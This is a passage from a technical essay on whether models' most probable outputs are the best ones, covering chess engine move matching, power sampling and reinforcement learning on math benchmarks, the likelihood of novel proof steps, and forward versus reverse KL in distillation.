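Here the stronger version of Leela matched people very slightly less often than the weaker one. The earlier study found a large rise, but the two studies' labels may not refer to the same networks. Both studies found that strong engines match strong players more often than they match weaker players. Maia-2's lead over the better version of Leela shrinks from 11 percentage points for players rated up to 1600 to 5 points for those over 2000. Extra searching raised Stockfish's match rate by 3.9 points for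 the best players and 0.6 points for the weakest group.

So greater strength has no single effect on how often a program chooses the moves people would choose. As a program learns the game, it matches people more often, because people also avoid terrible moves. Once it plays far better than they do, further gains may hardly change how often it matches them. None of these comparisons shows a large, steady fall in the match rate.

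The overlap between engine moves and human moves matters for detecting players who cheat by consulting an engine. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a study of such cheating, notes that agreement with an engine is an unreliable sign of it. A detector can instead look for moves that people in general, or that player in particular, would be unlikely to choose.

### How often is the commonest move the best one?

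Move matching compares an engine's moves with those of individual players, who may have made mistakes. To compare the best move with the most common one, we can use Maia's first choice as an estimate of the move players at a given level are most likely to make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that, across all test positions, the first choice of Maia's 1900 model matched the strongest version of Leela 63% of the time and Stockfish (at depth 15) 46% of the time. By this estimate, the most common move differs from the best move in 37% of positions if Leela defines the best move, and in 54% if Stockfish does.

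Both figures probably overstate the disagreement that matters, since the two engines agreed with each other only 47% of the time. Many positions have several moves of nearly equal value, and an engine's choice among them means little. When one move was much better than the rest, Maia and Leela both matched people more often. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg point out that the only good move is often obvious, as when a player can recapture a piece.

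Leela's choices also matched Maia's estimate of the most common human move more often than they matched individual players' moves, as the earlier account of voting would lead us to expect. But Maia predicted people's blunders better than Leela did, so at least some blunders are typical enough of human play for a model to learn.

A program's play can also become stronger and more human-like at the same time. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) took models that imitated people and added a search that favored winning moves but penalized departures from the human model's probabilities. This resembles the post-training objective, but with the KL divergence in the other direction.

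For 1900-rated players, Maia alone matched 53.2% of moves. With a moderate penalty the figure rose to 54.3%, and with the weakest penalty tested it fell to 52.4%. In Go, the corresponding figures for professionals were 57.8%, 58.5% and 57.1%. With some settings, the program won more than 90% of games against the original model and predicted people's moves better. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia's predictions worse, which suggests that whether search improves prediction depends on how closely it stays to the human model.

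This is probably because people look ahead too, and a model that only imitates their moves does not fully reproduce the results of that thinking. In chess, search helped most with the strongest players. Jacob and colleagues observed that the weakest Maia models, played at a low temperature, seemed to outplay the people they imitated, while the strongest models played worse than the people they imitated in all but the fastest games. The ChessFormers trained on weak players' games showed a similar pattern.

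### Changing the source of the targets

A model trained to predict doesn't have to predict what people would do. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first titled "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games but ignored the moves people made. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning for every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 ranges and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict which range each estimate fell in. Apart from some smoothing of the targets, this is the same kind of task as predicting the next token.

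The model estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without searching ahead. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It played far better than most of the people whose games supplied its training positions. Against other programs, it was rated 2299, below the 2713 of the Stockfish setting that supplied its training targets.

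Ruoss and colleagues also compared learning values with copying moves. Both models learned from Stockfish, which plays chess at a superhuman level, but the copying model learned only which move Stockfish rated best. When trained on the same number of games, the value model solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles and the copying model solved 65.7%. The value model was also 492 rating points stronger in a tournament. But each position supplies one best move and about 30 move values, so the value model had trained on far more examples. When each model trained on 40 million examples, the value model's rating lead fell to 252 points.

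The researchers mainly attribute the remaining lead to missing information, since a best-move label does not show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the game. They suspect that the copying model would largely catch up if it learned Stockfish's preferences over all the moves. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against imitation in general, and it does not compare copying people with copying an engine. It does suggest why a model can learn only a limited amount from a single example answer in text too, since the example does not show how much worse the alternatives would have been.

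The Chessformer study comes closer to changing only the source of the training games. Monroe and colleagues trained one architecture, unrelated to the ChessFormers mentioned earlier, to predict moves and results. Training it on human games produced Maia-3, the best predictor of people's moves in the earlier table. They also trained it on games Leela had played against itself, and the resulting model, Leela-CF, reached a rating of 2374 without search, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' largest model on the same scale. Building Leela-CF into the full Leela engine raised the engine's rating by more than 100 points, and versions of Leela with Chessformer networks beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

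The two models differed mainly in whose moves they predicted, but they also differed in size and in some inputs, and Leela-CF learned a distribution over moves instead of a single move. Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and performance need not conflict. They base this on one design serving both goals, though they trained a separate model for each.

### How far does this carry over to text?

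Like a chess or Go network, a language model trained to predict acquires the strengths and weaknesses of whatever it predicts, which for a base model is mostly human writing. The original AlphaGo's two stages of training also resemble pretraining and post-training, but the second stage is much easier to set up for a game than for a language model.

AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules of Go built in, so it could compute the position after any sequence of moves and score every finished game. The usual scoring methods are not well defined if play stops before the players have settled the boundaries, so Silver and colleagues used a method that a computer can always apply. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, at about 0.4 seconds per move. No comparable rule can score a legal opinion or a letter of condolence. Mathematics and programming are closer to games, because a computer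 can check a formal proof or run a program's tests.

Ratings by readers or reward models can take the place of wins, but they don't separate how good an answer is from how likely a person would be to write it as cleanly. A strange move that wins still counts as a full win, while a strange but excellent answer may get a low rating because its reader doesn't understand it or because of the typicality bias described earlier. Training on ratings could therefore pull a model back towards likely human text, which training on wins does not do.

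Self-play also gives the program an opponent that improves along with it, so the task stays difficult. A fixed set of questions becomes easier as a model improves, so someone has to find harder ones and a way to mark the answers.

The quality of text depends partly on following human conventions. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local custom even if self-play would arrive at a different solution that works equally well. Language is also a custom. A program can learn Go without seeing a human game, but nothing would lead a model that had never seen human text to write in English. Good writing therefore has to be somewhat plausible as human text, at least in vocabulary and grammar, even when it expresses an idea that no person would have had.

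The rates at which chess and Go programs agree with people can't be used to estimate how often the likeliest human text is also the best answer. A chess position has around 30 legal moves, each with a single name in the notation, but a question has countless possible answers, each with many wordings. Nobody can list them all and check whether the likeliest is also the best.

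## In mathematics, are the most probable solutions the correct ones?

Programs can check mathematical answers and formal proofs, so researchers can test whether a base model's more probable solutions are more often correct. They usually are on competition problems of moderate difficulty, but the connection weakens on harder problems. A new proof may also depend on a step that a model almost never writes, even though that step barely changes the likelihood of the whole text.

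### Sharpening whole solutions

Sampling from a power distribution is one way to favour a base model's more probable solutions. It gives each complete text x a probability proportional to p(x)^α, with α above 1. Sampling at a low temperature also applies a power, but to one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025) point out in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two methods can give different results even for texts of two tokens.

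Suppose each token is either *a* or *b*, and a model writes *ab* with probability 0.44, *ba* with probability 0.28, *bb* with probability 0.28, and never *aa*. Its first token is *a* with probability 0.44 and *b* with probability 0.56. A temperature of 0.5 squares these two probabilities, which gives weights of 0.194 for *a* and 0.314 for *b*, so *b* is still the more likely first token. The power distribution with α = 2 squares the probabilities of the complete texts instead. The only text that starts with *a* has a weight of 0.44², or 0.194, while the two that start with *b* have a combined weight of 0.28² + 0.28², or 0.157, so *a* is now the more likely first token. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the first token is *a* 55% of the time under the power distribution and 38% of the time at the low temperature.

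Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference as a correction to low temperature. Under the power distribution, the weight of a possible next token t is

p(t | text so far)^α × ζ(t)

where ζ(t) is found by raising the probability of every possible completion after t to the power α and adding up the results. In the example, ζ is 1 after a, because only one completion is possible, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after b. Multiplying the low-temperature weight of 0.314 by 0.5 gives the 0.157 above. The correction favours tokens after which the model is sure how to continue. Karan and Du expect this to help with reasoning, where a natural-looking early step can lead to a point from which no continuation is very likely.

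But the same correction can favour a wrong answer, because it puts a solution that can be written in many ways at a disadvantage against a mistake with one standard form. If ba and bb were two wordings of the correct answer and ab were a wrong one, the correct answer would have a probability of 56% under the model and only 45% under the power distribution.

### The Metropolis–Hastings sampler

Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require summing p(x)^α over every possible text, which is impossible in practice. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which uses only the ratio of two texts' probabilities, so the unknown sum cancels out. Their version, with α = 4, works as follows.

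1. Write a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far, keep everything before it and rewrite the rest.
3. Replace the current text x with the new text x′ with probability min{1, [p(x′) / p(x)]^α × q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)}, where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. Otherwise, keep x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add another block and return to step 2, until the solution is complete.

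The ratio of the q terms corrects for the fact that rewriting produces some texts more often than others. In the two-token example with α = 2, suppose every rewrite starts from the first token and uses the model's ordinary probabilities. If the current text is ba and the proposal is ab, the formula gives (0.44 / 0.28)² × (0.28 / 0.44) = 1.57, so the sampler always accepts the proposal. It accepts a move from ab to ba 64% of the time. After enough steps, the sampler visits each text in proportion to its probability under the power distribution.

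For a real solution, "enough steps" may be far more than is practical. Even ten steps per block generate about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a typical solution. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper with the main title *Reasoning with Sampling*, add that random positions are a poor choice for starting rewrites. A proof may depend on an early decision, such as whether to argue by induction or by contradiction. If that decision comes 20 tokens into a 600-token solution, only about one rewrite in 30 starts early enough to change it, and the others mostly rework details. Their sampler restarts more often where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped.

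### Results on competition problems

Karan and Du tested their sampler on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and compared it with reinforcement learning on similar problems.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
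| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling closed most of the gap to the trained model without using information about which answers were right. The correct solutions must therefore have generally been the more probable ones, and ordinary sampling scored low largely because their probability was still too low for them to be drawn often. But lowering the temperature alone produced 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained, with no extra computation. The Phi result is weak evidence that power sampling can beat reinforcement learning, because the training hardly improved that model in mathematics and lowered its score on a programming test from 21.3% to 13.4%.

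Accuracy was highest at a power of 4, not when likelihood was maximised, though it varied little at powers above 2. Karan and Du observe that the most likely solution need not be the best, even where more likely solutions tend to be better.

In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) added up the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of the model's uncertainty, over each answer and found that wrong answers tended to have higher totals than correct ones. Some of that difference may reflect length, since a longer answer has more terms to add. By concentrating the rewriting on uncertain passages, their method reached 75.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and ran much faster than the original sampler.

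### Is the power distribution responsible?

In October 2026, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these samplers do not reach the power distribution. The log-likelihoods of two competing versions of a passage can differ by tens of nats. A power of 4 multiplies these differences by four, so they decide almost every comparison, and the Metropolis–Hastings sampler moves to likelier text and then gets stuck. A newer method, sequential Monte Carlo, extends many partial solutions in parallel and periodically copies the more promising ones. In one run with 64 partial solutions, the final set descended from only six distinct beginnings.

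Talwar and colleagues then tried simpler ways of finding likely text. One was to generate several solutions at a low temperature and keep the most likely. Another was to generate 16 in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, replace them with copies of the four most likely. They also trained a model to match the power distribution itself. This can be done with the reward r = β(α − 1) log p(x), because the formula for the optimal post-trained model, p(x) × exp(r / β), then equals p(x)^α. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

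| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Likeliest of several solutions, by total | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Likeliest of several solutions, per token | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Likeliest partial solutions, every 64 tokens | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
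| Trained to match the power distribution | Collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Repeatedly keeping the most probable partial solutions achieved most of sequential Monte Carlo's gain over low-temperature sampling. Training a model to match the power distribution was the best method for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but not for Phi. With the base model, this training produced answers that were far too short. Very short texts can be the most probable, as with the empty translations. The samplers avoided this failure because they never got close enough to their target distribution.

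The rows for complete solutions give the most direct evidence on whether probable solutions are correct. For the base model, picking the solution with the highest likelihood per token raised accuracy by four points over a typical low-temperature solution, while picking the one with the highest total likelihood slightly lowered it. Likelihood therefore helps to rank a model's own solutions, but only modestly and only after correcting for length.

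Zhou and colleagues give a reason not to dismiss the samplers. In most of their tests, their improved version scored higher than picking from independent attempts that used at least as many tokens. Restarting at a decision point may simply be a more efficient way to search for likely solutions, which would fit Talwar and colleagues' explanation.

### Harder problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Karan and Du's sampler with Qwen3-4B-Base on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. On MATH500, the sampler had raised this model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, the model scored 9.6% with the sampler, about the same as with ordinary sampling. It scored 16.7% when it always took the most likely token, and 23.1% after reinforcement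 learning. Results for the 2025 exam and for a larger model were mixed, and the sampler never clearly beat always taking the most likely token.

One explanation is that the correct solution to a hard problem is often not among the more likely ones, so sharpening moves the model towards a typical mistake. Another is that the sampler itself fails. On AIME problems, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition roughly doubled, which looks like the likelihood trap. Each exam also has only 30 problems, and Zhou and colleagues report gains on the 2026 AIME with their version of the sampler.

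### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

If sharpening a base model gets close to the results of reinforcement learning, perhaps sharpening is all that reinforcement learning does. This could mean that training only makes the model produce more often outputs it could already produce, or that training favours the outputs that were already likely.

The difference between a power distribution and training on a reward matters when a correct solution is rare. Suppose a base model writes a correct solution 1% of the time and one particular wrong solution 50% of the time. Raising these probabilities to the power of 4 changes the odds of the correct solution against the wrong one from 1:50 to about 1:6,000,000. The formula for the optimal post-trained model, with β at 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, instead multiplies the correct solution's weight by e¹⁰, or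 about 22,000, which makes the odds 440:1 in its favour. Both methods require the base model to give the correct solution some probability, but only the reward can reverse the base model's ranking of complete solutions.

Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. It samples a group of attempts at each problem, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and makes the better attempts more probable. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the problem.

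### What happens over many attempts

To find out what a model can do at all, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

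Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and images, but their base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one run, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

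Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model and found that they resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write, but they tested only two problems. Karan and Du found the same pattern across MATH500.

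*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a smaller test. It examined 29 grade-school problems that a model got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely token, and right afterwards. The untrained model solved every one within 64 random attempts. In these cases, training made a correct solution the model's default answer but did not need to supply a new one.

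*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) helps explain why training can narrow a model's range. The researchers trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so lucky guesses could not count. Training with GRPO improved results when the model had few attempts at each problem but worsened them when it had many. Among the correct proofs in each group of attempts, training usually raised the probability of those that were likelier to begin with, and almost never raised that of the least likely.

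The reward treated all correct proofs alike, so this bias came from how the algorithm learned. He and colleagues changed the reward so that, in a group of 32, the most probable correct proof earned 0.75 and the least probable earned almost 1. The untrained model had solved 7,707 of 9,600 training problems. Standard GRPO solved 7,860 during training, and the best version with the new reward solved 8,065. The new reward also improved results when the model had many attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore does not necessarily cause the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

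### Abilities the base model did not show

Some models learn to solve problems that they never solved in testing before training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) introduced families of artificial programming problems on which models failed even with many attempts. After a long period of almost no reward in training, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that models learn only what they can already do, but a model that never succeeds in testing may still have a small chance of success. A solution with a probability of one in 10,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts, and training can include many more attempts.

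*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning at a much larger scale, using a trillion-parameter base model. The share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training, then levelled off while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. The paper describes this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. But it attributes the discoveries to abilities that lay dormant after pretraining, and calls the knowledge from pretraining a "rigid upper bound".

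A new ability could also come from combining old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that as training makes a model more reliable at simple steps, the model can chain them into solutions it did not produce before. This is plausible because a ten-step solution succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts when each step is 50% reliable, but 60% of the time when each step is 95% reliable. Whether a model learns to combine steps seems to depend on which examples it has seen. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples with two parts learned to solve problems with three to five, but models that had seen only single parts did not improve. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training gave strong gains on familiar kinds of mathematics problems, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

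*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features of a model's internal activity that had no measurable link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. The paper presents this as a sign that the model developed new reasoning. It could also mean that the model began to use a rare existing behaviour more often.

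### How often must a model succeed by chance?

Much of this disagreement may be about how many attempts the training allows. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simple text game, using small models trained from scratch so that the researchers knew exactly what each had seen. A player has to open a chest with a key or a hammer. The key usually works, but a few chests have had their locks changed, and only the hammer opens them. For chests whose locks seldom change, the best policy is to switch to the hammer after the key fails twice.

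The researchers varied how often the pretraining games showed this switch. When it appeared in one in 23 such decisions, most training runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in one in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer in those runs because it kept rewarding the key. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the one-in-232 rate.

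The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won predicted whether a run learned to switch. When that number was about 35, half of the runs learned to switch. If an action succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, so a run would need about 2,200 groups to expect 35 with a success. The threshold of 35 varied with the training method and the size of the model.

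Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also found that most runs learned to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one kind of obstacle during training, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points, because training had reinforced a general habit of switching. A model can therefore learn to solve a problem that it never solved by chance, provided that the same approach succeeded often enough on other problems.

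### Which choices change?

Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for the tokens responsible for the trained model's improvement over the base model on AIME problems. They had the base model write each solution, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy.

The trained model almost always began with "Alright", and making the base model do the same recovered 35% of the gain by itself. Rules that inserted "Wait", another of the trained model's habits, made the results much worse. Most of the remaining gain came from choosing the right words, usually ordinary ones, in the right places. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same positions gave only a small part of that gain.

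So the useful token was often not the base model's first choice. Sharpening could also produce this result, because a power distribution can reverse the order of two next tokens, as the example with a and b showed. But power sampling failed on the same problems, which is better evidence that sharpening alone does not explain the gain.

The mixed method also kept more variety. Over 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the base model and the trained model each solved about 61.5%. Its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. The result means that the trained model's choices can be useful in solutions it rarely writes itself. Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not claim that training created new lines of reasoning.

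### From plausible proofs to checked ones

A solution to a problem with a numerical answer can be right for the wrong reasons, so proofs are a stricter test. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave leading models the problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad when they came out, and had human experts mark the full proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. The models usually presented their flawed proofs as complete. They had learned the style of proofs better than they had learned to prove things, so a reader who judged by style could easily have been fooled.

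That result is now out of date. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and many of the proofs also had Lean versions. If Lean accepts a proof, its style no longer matters, and people need only check that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction (reported by Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

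Experts had looked for a proof and not found one, which is strong evidence that people were unlikely to write this one. It is weaker evidence about base models, which might have given the construction a higher probability than the experts' failure suggests. Famous successes are a selected group, so this case is not evidence about AI proofs in general. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tested models on a random sample of conjectures. The models' answers contained many lemmas and theorems but very few new definitions. The paper treats this as one sign that the models seldom produced novel solutions, but notes that a proof can be original without defining anything new.

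### The likelihood cost of an insight

An original step may hardly affect the log-likelihood of a proof. Suppose a proof is 5,000 tokens long and has an average surprisal (negative log-probability) of 0.5 nats per token under a base model, or 2,500 nats in total. One step depends on an idea that the model would write only once in a million times. That idea adds ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, which is 0.6% of the total. If the model had been certain of that step, the average would have been 0.497 nats per token instead of 0.500.

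Differences in wording can easily hide an effect of this size. Choosing a phrase half as probable as the usual one lowers the log-likelihood by 0.69 nats, so 20 such choices lower it by about as much as the idea does. A clumsy write-up of the brilliant proof and an elegant write-up of a routine one could differ by far more than 14 nats in either direction. Wording can also hide the effect of a subtle error, which may take only a few tokens. Total likelihood is therefore a poor indicator of whether a proof is original or correct.

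The chance of finding the proof depends far more on the idea than on the wording. Most of the 2,500 nats come from choices of wording, and many other wordings would have worked equally well, but the proof is impossible without the idea. If the idea comes up once in a million attempts, the chance of seeing it in 1,024 attempts is about 0.1%. *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving* (2026) makes the general point that if a proof needs k key techniques and each has a probability below δ, the probability of writing the proof is at most δ^k. Three ideas with a probability of one in 1,000 each would add only 21 nats to the proof's total, but finding all three together would take about a billion attempts.

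Sharpening makes such an idea even harder to find. If a routine but mistaken step is a million times more likely than the idea, and the texts containing them are otherwise equally probable, raising the probabilities to the power of 4 makes the mistaken step 10²⁴ times more likely. Reinforcement learning on that problem alone would also be difficult, requiring about 35 million attempts in groups of 16 if the threshold of 35 successful groups applied.

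A model that reasons before it answers can improve these odds, because the probability of a step depends on what comes before it. After pages of failed approaches, an idea that had a one-in-a-million chance at the start might have a one-in-100 chance. Its surprisal would fall from 14 nats to 4.6, and a checker could find it among a few hundred attempts. Whether such a proof counts as improbable depends on whether we calculate its probability given the theorem alone or given the reasoning as well.

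Nobody appears to have published the likelihood of the Unique Games proof, or of any comparable 2026 proof, under a base model. The nearest attempt is *Proof Perplexity* (Das and Banerjee, 2026), which examines Claude's proof that over two thirds of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function are both simple (not repeated) and on the critical line. (A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which puts all of these zeros on that line, followed in November 2026.) The paper scores each part of the Lean proof by how easily an automated prover can rebuild it from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and by how much its structure resembles what the library already contains. Despite its name, the measure does not use a language model's probabilities.

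By this measure, most of the proof is surprising, since 1,992 of its 2,399 parts received the maximum score. One of them is a theorem that John von Neumann published in 1937, which scored high only because the Mathlib library lacked it. An inequality that Anthropic singled out as the proof's new idea received about half the maximum. The measure mostly records what is missing from Mathlib, and Das and Banerjee themselves warn against reading it as a count of new ideas.

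A direct test would need a base model whose training data ended before the proof appeared. Researchers would have to measure the key step's probability separately, because the total for the whole proof would hide it, and compare it with the probability of the model's most likely continuation at the same point. They would need to do this both with and without the reasoning that led to the proof. When a company keeps its base model and reasoning records private, only that company can run the complete test on its proofs.

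## What does a student model keep when it learns a teacher's most probable answers?

A student model tends to keep its teacher's most common kinds of answer and lose the rarer ones. This helps when the teacher is usually right, because the student drops the teacher's occasional mistakes. But if the teacher's best answers are rare, the student loses those too, unless its training also rewards quality.

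### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Developers use distillation at several stages of training, from pretraining small models such as Google's Gemma 3 to strengthening the reasoning of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model.

The simplest method is to train the student on answers the teacher has written. If the developers can see the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student to match the teacher's whole distribution over the next token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself and the teacher supplies a probability for each token.

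In distillation, the student imitates a model instead of people, so the earlier results on imitation apply. But the teacher has usually been through post-training, so its probable answers may be ones that few people would write.

### Forward and reverse KL

Let p now be the teacher's distribution and π the student's. Forward KL, KL(p ‖ π), averages over the teacher's answers, and reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p), averages over the student's.

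Forward KL penalises a student for rarely giving answers that the teacher often gives. If the teacher gives an answer 10% of the time and the student gives it once in a million times, that answer adds 0.1 × ln 100,000, or 1.15 nats, to forward KL and almost nothing to reverse KL. Reverse KL penalises a student for often giving answers that the teacher rarely gives. If the two probabilities are swapped, the answer adds 1.15 nats to reverse KL and almost nothing to forward KL.

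Training on the teacher's written answers minimises forward KL, just as pretraining does with human text. A student that can match its teacher exactly brings both forward and reverse KL to zero. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that minimising either one changes a student in nearly the same way once it is close to its teacher. The choice between them matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher or starts far from it.

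For a student that has finished training on forward KL, they prove that

average entropy of student = average entropy of teacher + remaining forward KL

A student is therefore more random than its teacher by exactly the amount that it falls short of the teacher. The same holds for pretraining, where people are the teacher, and it implies that a base model's entropy on its training text should equal its loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2, a family of open models, and found close agreement. They conclude that base models err mainly by giving probability to text outside the data, rather than by being too sure of the most likely tokens. This may partly explain why raters disliked plain samples from GPT-2 and preferred samples at lower temperatures.

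### A student that can learn only one kind of answer

Suppose 60% of a teacher's answers are mediocre, 30% are wrong and 10% are excellent, and the student can learn only one kind. If it learns that kind perfectly, its reverse KL is the negative logarithm of that kind's share of the teacher's answers. *CoDMD* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of video generators, derives this rule for any teacher whose outputs fall into separate groups.

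The last two columns of the table show the reward minus β times the reverse KL, so the highest number is best. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a mediocre one and 1 for an excellent one.

| Kind of answer | Teacher's share | Reverse KL | With reward, β = 0.5 | With reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 60% | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Wrong | 30% | 1.20 | −0.60 | −0.12 |
| Excellent | 10% | 2.30 | −0.15 | 0.77 |

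Without a reward, the student gives mediocre answers, because they have the lowest reverse KL. With a reward, it gives excellent answers only if their reward exceeds that of mediocre answers by more than (2.30 − 0.51)β, or 1.79β. Here the difference is 0.5, so β must be below about 0.28.

Forward KL can't be used to rank these students, because it is infinite for any student that never gives one of the teacher's possible answers. It favors students that spread their probability too widely. Suppose that half of a student's answers follow the teacher's mixture and the other half are nonsense that the teacher would never write. Its forward KL is ln 2, or 0.69, while its reverse KL is infinite. Minimizing reverse KL therefore selects the mediocre student, while minimizing forward KL selects the one that writes nonsense half the time, although 5% of that student's answers are excellent.

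Mode-seeking therefore selects the teacher's most common kind of answer, which is the best kind only if the teacher is usually good. The student that gives only mediocre answers still scores higher on average than its teacher (0.5 versus 0.4), because it no longer gives wrong answers. But it also never gives an excellent answer, while the teacher has a 65% chance of giving at least one in ten tries.

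Reverse KL also depends on how well the student can copy each kind of answer, because any remaining divergence from that kind is added to the total. Suppose a better teacher gives 60% excellent answers and 30% wrong ones, but the student's best imitation of the excellent answers still diverges from them by 0.8 nats. Reverse KL is then 0.51 + 0.8 = 1.31 nats if the student imitates only the excellent answers, and 1.20 nats if it imitates only the wrong ones, which it can copy perfectly. Minimising reverse KL would therefore lead the student to the wrong answers.

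Real students learn a mixture of many kinds, so the effect is usually milder than in this example.

### Learning from the student's own attempts

A student trained only on its teacher's text gets no training in continuing from its own mistakes, which can pile up in a long answer. In two projects from 2023, the student wrote its own training text and the teacher scored it.

In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) minimised reverse KL over whole responses. They argued that a small model cannot cover everything a large one does and should concentrate on the main part. In one experiment, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model taught a 7-billion-parameter one to follow instructions. GPT-4 scored responses to three sets of requests, and the table gives each model's total score as a percentage of the reference answers' total.

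| Model and training | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, human-written answers | 73.0 | 69.2 | 61.6 |
| 7B, teacher's next-token probabilities | 73.7 | 70.5 | 62.7 |
| 7B, teacher's written answers | 73.6 | 71.5 | 62.6 |
| 7B, MiniLLM | 76.4 | 73.1 | 64.1 |
| 13B teacher | 79.0 | 75.5 | 65.1 |

GPT-4's taste for predictable text could inflate such scores, but human volunteers also preferred MiniLLM's responses to those of the other students.

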